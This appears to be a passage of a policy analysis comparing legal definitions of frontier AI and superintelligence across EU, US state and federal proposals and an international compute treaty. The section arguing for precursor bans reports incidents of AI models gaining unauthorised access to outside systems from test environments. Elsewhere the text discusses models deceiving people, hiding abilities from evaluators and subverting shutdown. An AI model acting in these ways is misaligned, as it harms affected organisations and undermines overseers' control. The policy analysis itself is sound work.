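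This design is more robust than a compute threshold alone because officials and developers can each correct the threshold's mistakes. Its weakness is how it defines "high-impact capabilities". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives the Act's explanation, which is capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. On a literal reading, only one or two models might qualify at any time, and the developer of a year-old model could contest its status simply because rivals had improved. The Commission may well reject that reading, but the vagueness of the definition gives it a reason to rely on the compute figure in practice.

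### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a series of definitions that build on each other, according to AGORA's copy of the law. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53 does not include the performance test or the cost floor of SB 1047.

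Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers, those with revenue above the threshold, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Several consequences of the wording are easy to miss:

- Specialised biology models are outside the law however much compute they use, because they are not foundation models. SB 53 has no equivalent of the order's 10^23 rule.
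- The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.
- A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the law looks at the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use.
- Revenue means all revenue. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would count as large, while a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales would not.

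New York's original RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition also included any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 removed the minimum compute cost and the distillation clause, and replaced a test of spending on compute with California's revenue test.

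The distillation clause mainly reached smaller models from large companies, because the original Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small firm with one cheap distilled model was exempt even with the clause. The clause was still valuable, since smaller models from large companies can be very capable, and none of the three state laws now has a rule for them.

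Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law is the first to require outside audits. Its scope is the same as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the thresholds as 10^26 operations and, for the heavier duties, $500 million in revenue. The Illinois law and New York's amended Act take effect on 1 January 2027.

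Because the three states share one definition, companies don't have to count the same training run in three ways. The shared definition also means that a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP falls outside all three laws.

### Three invented developers

Three invented companies show how the European and Californian rules differ.

The large laboratory has $20 billion in revenue and trains a model with two trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

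The small firm has $30 million in revenue. It trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating one trillion of those tokens with the laboratory's model took another 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rich firm has $10 billion in revenue, all from AI, and unusually good methods. Its model matches the laboratory's but took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | EU: systemic risk? | California: frontier model? | California: heavier duties? |
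|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes, by presumption | Yes | Yes |
| Small firm, distilled model | By presumption if the teacher's writing counts; otherwise only on its capabilities or by designation | No | No |
| Rich firm, efficient model | Yes, by presumption | No | No |

The laboratory is easy to classify because, to rebut the European presumption, it would have to argue that one of the best models in the world lacks high-impact capabilities.

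Whether the EU presumption applies to the small firm depends on whether the compute used to generate the teacher's text counts towards the total. The student's own training took just under 10^25 FLOP, and including the teacher's text brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25. Epoch AI interprets the EU rules as including it. If that is right, the firm, which has few lawyers, has to show that its model is harmless or accept the duties. In California the firm has no duties under either count. This spares it unnecessary work if the model is mediocre, but leaves a serious gap if distillation has passed on the teacher's knowledge of pathogens.

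The case of the rich firm shows the larger flaw in California's rule. The firm has no duties, even though its revenue is twenty times the state's threshold and its model is as capable as the laboratory's, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute test. If the firm had also trained a larger model above 10^26 FLOP, it would be a large frontier developer, but its published framework would only have to cover its frontier models, which still would not include the efficient model.

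### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company above that threshold would qualify regardless of what its latest model had cost.

They argue partly that training compute is becoming harder to define. They ask whether a failed training run counts, what to do about a model that keeps learning after release, and how to treat a small model that uses a design discovered by an earlier model the law covers. A law would have to settle each question, and different states might settle them differently. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and legislators are better at tracking it.

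They also argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens might work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. All of these cases would be hard to cover in a law about individual models, but a law about the company can require it to manage them.

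US law already regulates some industries, such as banking, according to company size. Banks' products change quickly, and one bad process can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators instead approve individual drugs, which change little after they leave the factory. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect, because developers keep modifying their models and a released model's safety depends on continuous monitoring.

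A capability trigger would avoid the problems of counting compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. A spending trigger removes that incentive because it doesn't depend on test results.

The objection that companies could stay below the limit by splitting their research among subsidiaries is weak. Courts and bank regulators have long treated firms under common control as one, and so few companies are near the frontier that such a split would be noticed. SB 53 already counts a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates.

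The harder objection is that dangerous abilities spread to smaller companies. If better methods cut the cost of training a dangerous model to a few million dollars, its developer's research budget could be far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and argue that the leading companies would need special rules even if smaller companies could build dangerous models. SB 53's findings also acknowledge that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

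The case for covering companies is therefore strongest for loss of control and automated AI research, which are likely to appear first at the companies with the most resources. It is weakest for biological weapons, where one downloadable model from a small firm could be enough to create the risk. The sample clause also depends partly on capability, because it counts only research that aims at models with reasoning comparable to or better than typical human cognition. A large technology company could therefore dispute which of its projects belong in the total.

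### Partial adoption and Anthropic's framework

Legislators have so far used company size mostly as an extra condition. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, from June 2026, goes further. As Baker Botts summarises it, the framework would cover only developers that train models meeting a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, and that have either over $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or over $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

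The framework covers a developer that meets the compute test and either the revenue test or the research spending test. The research test closes the gap that lets a well-funded start-up without sales avoid California's heavier duties. Only revenue from AI counts, so the supermarket chain is excluded unless it also spends heavily on research. Of the invented developers, the large laboratory and the rich firm would qualify but the small firm would not, so the framework has the same weakness on biological weapons. It also describes an expected move from compute to capability as the basis for coverage.

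AEGIS, the draft federal bill that followed, puts the framework's ideas into legal form and separates regulating a developer from blocking its model. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then halt the model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

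Separating the decisions lets each use a suitable measure. Company size and compute are good enough for deciding who should submit to tests, because a mistake means some paperwork for a large company, but they would be a poor basis for blocking a product. The weakness is that the second step covers only models that pass through the first, so no evaluator will report a dangerous model from a company below the size threshold.

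### Keeping a definition current

The US supercomputer export controls of the 1990s are the main precedent for a hardware threshold that technical progress made outdated. The controls set a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which the Clinton administration kept raising so that American manufacturers could keep selling computers that had become ordinary. Eventually MTOPS itself stopped being a useful measure.

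Officials could raise the outdated threshold, but a new threshold could not fix an outdated unit of measurement. Training compute may be becoming outdated too. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would catch many efficient models for a while, but it would not help if future gains come mainly from tools or from longer reasoning after training. An agency therefore needs the power to change the unit as well as the threshold.

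Executive Order 14110 let the Department of Commerce change which measures the definition used, since "technical conditions" could cover almost anything measurable. The final version of SB 1047 let the responsible agency change only the FLOP thresholds. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, the drafters removed this power and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations.

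The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether the definitions still describe the frontier, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. It also has to aim for tests that are simple and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict, since a FLOP count is simple and can be estimated before training, but it describes the frontier poorly and is hard for outsiders to verify. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes another law.

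Unlike California's agency, New York's regulator has broad authority to make rules, including further reporting requirements, according to Cooley. But a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute, so changing the 10^26 threshold probably requires a new law there too. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a yearly report from 2028 with any recommended updates. The engrossed version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would require the same from 2029. At a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 will take about 10^25 by the time Illinois receives its first report.

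The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary and to add benchmarks as technology develops. It has been slow to do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the threshold as outdated, with tens of models expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The text in force in late July still set the threshold at 10^25.

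There is a case for raising the European compute threshold, which covers a growing number of ordinary models, and for lowering the Californian one, which misses some of the best. Europe can raise its threshold more safely because the capability test and the Commission's power to designate models would still apply below it. That protection depends on the Commission being willing to examine models one by one, and the low priority given to the systemic-risk criteria suggests that it may not be.

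### What US courts allow

A US federal agency would have less freedom than the Commission. It normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. The process takes several months to several years, and a White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If rulemaking takes 18 months and efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a threshold that was right at the start will be about 5 to 15 times too high when it takes effect.

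Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for good cause. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China. Congress could also set a deadline for updates or shorten the comment period.

Courts may also reject the definition itself. Federal judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, but the Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today the judges would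 choose whichever reading they found more faithful to the statute.

"Frontier model" is at least as open to dispute as "small electric motor". If Congress passed the May 2024 version of SB 1047 as a federal law without saying who decides how much compute matches the performance of a 2024 model, an agency that published a figure each year could face a lawsuit each year. Congress can largely avoid this by explicitly telling the agency to define the term and update the definition.

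Even explicit permission may not be enough for a large change. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years when a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with very little compute. If the agency switched to a capability test, a sceptical court might decide that Congress had never clearly allowed it, and so block the kind of change that the supercomputer controls needed.

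Giving an agency very broad permission carries a smaller risk under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to agencies. A statute now needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test under which Congress makes the policy decisions and agencies fill in details. The safest wording would probably state the law's purpose, list compute, capability and company spending as permitted measures, and say explicitly that the agency may replace one measure with another.

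### Proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, they would not outlaw advanced systems.

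The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Act would set obligations based on what a system can do. Companies that train the largest and most capable models would have to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, while companies that only use other firms' AI would have the lightest duties. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. In September, Trahan's office expected the bill to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in force and set no binding federal safety standards.

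Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A capability test suits this rule better than it suits rules about training, because the model already exists when the developer applies. Compute or company size would still be useful for deciding who must apply, so that a developer cannot avoid review by judging its own model harmless.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A definition based on company size suits the first measure, because the evaluators would see a company's small models and internal experiments as well as its largest training runs. It suits liability less well, because a size threshold would deny a claim under the Act to a person harmed by a small firm's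 model, who has suffered just as much as one harmed by a large firm's.

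## Bans on superintelligence and what exactly they ban

A ban needs a more accurate definition than a reporting rule does, because mistakes do far more harm. Suppose developers train 100 large models in a year, two of them dangerous, and evaluators have a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, the evaluators would flag about five harmless models, and there is a 19% chance that they would miss at least one dangerous one. Under a reporting rule, five companies would file unnecessary reports, whereas under a criminal ban their staff could go to prison, and one missed model might cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

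Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

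In their early summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare its penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an inspector can identify weapons-grade uranium by measuring it, whereas nobody knows which measurement would identify a superintelligence, because nobody has built one yet.

The House and Senate versions of the bill are both in committee, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors could change the wording if they reintroduce the bill.

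### Two definitions of superintelligence

The bill's definition of superintelligence has already changed once, and a system that only matches human performance no longer meets it. Under the summary of 3 September, a system was superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also uses "exceeds" and "most domains".

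Whether a ban covers systems that match human performance or only those that exceed it could decide a criminal case. Suppose a system scores 80 on a test, give or take 4, and people also average 80. An expert witness could reasonably testify that the system matches human performance, but no prosecutor could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system exceeds human performance.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors published their summary, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might be AGI. A prosecutor could have used that remark as evidence under the "match or exceed" wording, but it would help much less under the new wording, because a system can be as good as people at most things without being better.

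Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. If a system beats the median adult in 70 of 100 domains, the median professional in 45, and the best specialist in 15, it exceeds human performance in most domains only on the first comparison. The result also depends on how tasks are counted. A calculator beats people at trillions of tasks if every sum is a separate task, but at only one if arithmetic is a single domain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) shortened the test to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which, read literally, could include a calculator.

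In public remarks, the sponsors describe something narrower than what the bill would ban. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) quotes Sanders describing a mind that is smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar also mentioned AI defying shutdown commands. The bill's human-performance test doesn't require a system to escape human control or defy shutdown, so the bill would ban even a perfectly obedient system that met the test.

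The bill needs a precise definition all the more because the meaning of "superintelligence" is becoming less clear. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, so the term could soon officially cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

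The bill also counts a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test is more closely tied to civilisational harm, and it does not require general ability. A system that excelled at hacking, persuasion and strategy could qualify even if it did not outperform people at most other tasks, such as chemistry. Meeting either test is enough, so the bill also covers a harmless system that outperforms people.

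Evaluators cannot test for disempowerment by letting a system attempt it. They would have to test separate skills and argue that together these would be enough, and a capable system might hide some of them. Whether a system could succeed also depends on the setting, since a million copies of a model might manage what a hundred could not. According to the sponsors' release, disempowerment also includes overthrowing the federal government. That criterion is more specific but probably sets a lower bar, because an AI that could topple one government might still fail against the rest of the world.

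The summary of 3 September also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach human performance. The later release omits this phrase, although a release need not repeat every clause of a bill. Whether the phrase applies matters a great deal, because a change to the test software alone sharply raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. If a ban ignored such changes, a company could sell a system that would reach the limit once a single software setting was changed.

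"Easily" would need its own definition, though. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero far better at mathematics using a fifth as much compute as pretraining. That would be easy for a leading laboratory but not for most universities. A usable clause would set a budget, for example by covering any modification that costs less than 1% as much as the original training run.

### Precursor characteristics and the pause

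The bill bans much more than superintelligence. As Del Schlangen explains in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and deployment includes use inside a company.

The first capability is to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors' summary lists among the dangerous capabilities that the new department would have developers remove.

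The precursor clause would probably decide most cases, because a developer is likely to build a system that can greatly accelerate AI research, or deceive people, well before one that beats humans in most domains. The wording of the human-performance test would then matter mainly if Congress removed or narrowed that clause.

The pause uses a simpler test, based on training compute. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before developing it and get approval before deploying it publicly.

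Developers could apply the 10^25 threshold before training, but it tracks capability only roughly. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, would be above it, though much better models now exist. A small model distilled from a frontier one could be below it. The threshold would also become less effective if the department took long to set up. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a run just under 10^25 could match one that needs about 9 × 10^25 today.

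### Four systems under the bill

Applying each clause to four systems shows how differently the clauses work. The last is a hypothetical system that does AI research as well as a good laboratory's staff but has no other unusual abilities.

| System | Exceeds people in most domains? | Could disempower humanity? | Has a precursor characteristic? | Trained with 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
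| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | No | No | Probably not | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, on a literal reading | Very probably |
| Automated AI researcher | No | Probably not alone | Yes | Depends on its training |

A calculator falls outside every clause as long as courts treat arithmetic as one domain rather than counting each sum separately. A chess program is superhuman in only one domain, so a test of superintelligence needs to require breadth. But some chess programs improve by playing against themselves, and a lawyer could read that literally as modifying their own functions. A poker program that bluffs arguably deceives humans. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring either case, but a law that carries prison sentences should not rely on their restraint to exclude such programs.

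Astra's abilities are so uneven that a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it exceeds people in most domains. The precursor clause does not require such proof. OpenAI says that Astra meets the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which makes it a strong candidate for the clause's hacking characteristic even if it is weak in other areas.

The automated researcher might build a superintelligence within a year or two, but only the precursor clause reliably covers it. It is not superintelligent under either definition, and an efficient developer might train it with less than 10^25 operations.

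### Does the bill already ban today's models?

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories already run. The sponsors say in their own release that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, which are two of the listed characteristics. Whether current models accelerate research "greatly" is debatable, but a model can also meet the clause by automating research, and the clause sets no minimum for how much it must automate.

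This is a fair reading of the words. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. A court could decide that "automate the process" means the whole process rather than many of its steps, which would exclude those agents. If it decided otherwise, developers could face prison.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. People act recklessly, roughly, when they know about a serious risk and ignore it. OpenAI's chief scientist has written that models gain new abilities at levels of training that nobody can predict, so any frontier developer knows that its next model might display a precursor. On a strict reading, starting a large training run could itself be reckless. Courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and Landes writes that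 the bill still needs, among other things, a definition that would survive constitutional scrutiny.

Under the ban on possession, a laboratory that discovers deception in its own model possesses a banned system from that moment, even if it wants to keep the model only to study the problem. Unless the department could grant exemptions quickly, the safest legal strategy would be to avoid looking for deception. The same clause could apply to anyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model.

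Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who would accept a temporary pause and has long wanted a federal AI agency, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He argues that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also considers the proposal naive about how hard benchmarking is, and thinks it focuses too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on present ones. He was responding to the summary of 3 September, but the change to "exceeds" does not address any of these objections.

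Marcus prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in software, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build systems with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align and control them.

This is probably better than a permanent ban, because misclassifying a system leads to a review rather than a prosecution. It also gives companies a reason to work on safety, since success would let them proceed. But if nobody could provide high assurance, the rule would amount to a ban anyway. A weak authority might also accept poor evidence. "The current frontier" would need a date, or the permitted level would rise with every approved model.

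A statement backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), likewise proposes a prohibition that could be lifted once there is scientific consensus and public support. This is stricter than Aguirre's version because individual developers could not meet those conditions by themselves.

### The case for acting on precursors

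The bill is partly meant to cover abilities that AI already has. Casar said in the sponsors' release that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans. To argue for acting now, Sanders's office cited several incidents from 2026. MeriTalk reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also accessed four other services, that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from test environments, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in the test setup. The office also argued that major AI companies had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and had done little to keep those promises.

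The best argument for a precursor ban is that a ban on superintelligence alone is hardest to enforce once superintelligence exists, which is the one situation Congress wrote it for. If the department needs six months to investigate a system, win in court and order its destruction, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best systems' horizons will roughly triple during the case. And if a system could disempower humanity, a court order might no longer be enough to destroy it.

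Supporters also answer the complaint about vague wording. *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition on the civic platform Resistbot, attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the argument that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late to act on. This is true of much civil regulation, where experts can settle doubtful cases before anyone is punished, but it is a weaker defence of a clause that makes possession a crime.

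The Los Angeles Times quotes two industry employees who support the bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is evidence that some people inside the industry share the sponsors' concern, but it does not help with wording the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that is also concerned about superintelligence, did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

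Casar responds to the worry about China by arguing that Chinese developers train on American models, so American rules and export controls would slow them too. This is partly right, since ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones closely. But a domestic ban would only delay superintelligence, which is why the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements.

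The precursor clause could be much narrower and keep most of this benefit. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Schlangen points out that the current bill uses that term once and never defines it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. The words "without human input" would exempt most current research, but a company might also escape the ban by paying one person to approve each step. A better clause would limit how much faster a laboratory's research goes with AI than without it.

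### A definition of superintelligence for study

An earlier Senate bill defines superintelligence but does not ban it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025 to create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Congress Docket summarises its definition of superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, outperforms humans across domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. The definition is about as vague as Sanders and Casar's, but it does less harm because the bill uses it to set what the programme studies, and misreading it would not carry a prison sentence.

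ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) uses a different definition to determine who has duties, classing a system as "advanced" if it exceeds 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the law by switching to another kind of arithmetic. Developers above the threshold would have to take part in the tests and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Deploying a system without complying would cost at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a leading company could survive.

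The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but according to Congress Docket, Congress would have to approve it. The delay could be serious because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP and would be exempt from the tests in the meantime. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### A treaty that limits computation

Countries that want to stop superintelligence everywhere have to check one another's compliance. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose founder argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. They define superintelligence as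 AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but none of the treaty's limits on training depends on whether a system meets that definition. The limits apply to compute:

| Size of new training run | Treatment | Approximate cost at $2 per chip-hour | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval | Under $14,000 | Under 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million | 18 days to 5 years |
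| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over $1.4 million | Over 5 years |

The costs and times assume, as before, that a chip reaches 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. The treaty also bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and these figures show why. A hidden group of 16 chips could exceed the lower threshold in less than three weeks but would need about five years to exceed the upper one. The ban offers less protection against someone who can link many sites. A hundred such groups, with about $50 million of chips in total, could reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if linking them caused no loss of speed.

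The upper threshold is very low. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute and has not proved especially dangerous. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but prohibit training new ones with that much compute. It would therefore ban many harmless models to be sure of stopping the dangerous ones.

They accept this because the two leading countries, the United States and China, do not trust each other. To enforce a capability limit, each would have to give the other's inspectors access to its best secret models. Both would also have to agree on the tests and trust that the models were not hiding their abilities. Chips are easier to check because they are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Governments could track new chips from the factory, look for existing ones through purchase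 records and electricity use, and put inspectors in data centres. The inspectors would initially need physical access to tell whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one.

Compute limits fail if researchers keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

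The research restrictions bring back some of the vagueness that the compute limits avoid. A method for training self-driving cars more cheaply might also work for language models, and somebody would have to judge whether the restrictions covered it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that progress in AI would make the treaty less effective. A year of sixfold improvement has passed since they proposed it, so the upper threshold would now have to be about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to allow only the capability that 10^24 FLOP corresponded to in November 2025.

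They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese agreement without wider enforcement might hold for a couple of years. National proposals continue. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the British MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill written by the campaign group ControlAI, although such bills rarely become law.

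### Banning an outcome, a precursor or an input

A ban on superintelligence targets the outcome people fear and leaves developers free to build everything else, but it is the hardest to apply in time. A ban on a precursor ability takes effect earlier, but lawmakers have to predict which ability will lead to superintelligence, and the same ability may be useful in medicine or software. A ban on an input, such as large amounts of compute, takes effect earliest and is the only one that rival countries could check without giving each other access to their best models. However, it restricts more harmless work than the other two, and it becomes less effective as better methods reduce the inputs needed.

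Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and discovers in testing that it can run a whole AI research programme by itself. Under an outcome ban, the company has done nothing illegal, because the model is not superintelligent. The training run is also below the American pause's 10^25 threshold, though the treaty would have banned it. Sanders and Casar's precursor clause covers the model, but it makes the company's discovery evidence of a crime.

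Penalties should depend on what a developer could have known. Prison makes sense for someone who secretly trains above a published compute limit or hides chips from inspectors, because that person can check the rule in advance. If testing reveals a precursor ability, the law should require the company to stop using the model, secure it and tell the regulator within days, and should reserve criminal penalties for concealment. The company in the example could then report its discovery without admitting to a crime, and the regulator would learn about the model while it was still held at one site.

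## Judging that a threshold has been crossed

Before a company can report that its model is able to run an AI research programme, somebody has to judge that it can. For now that is usually the company itself, under a voluntary framework that it wrote. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the fullest public record. In August 2026 the company judged that it had not reached the threshold. It then let an outside evaluator examine its internal data, and in November it announced that it had reached the threshold.

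### Ability, evaluation and response

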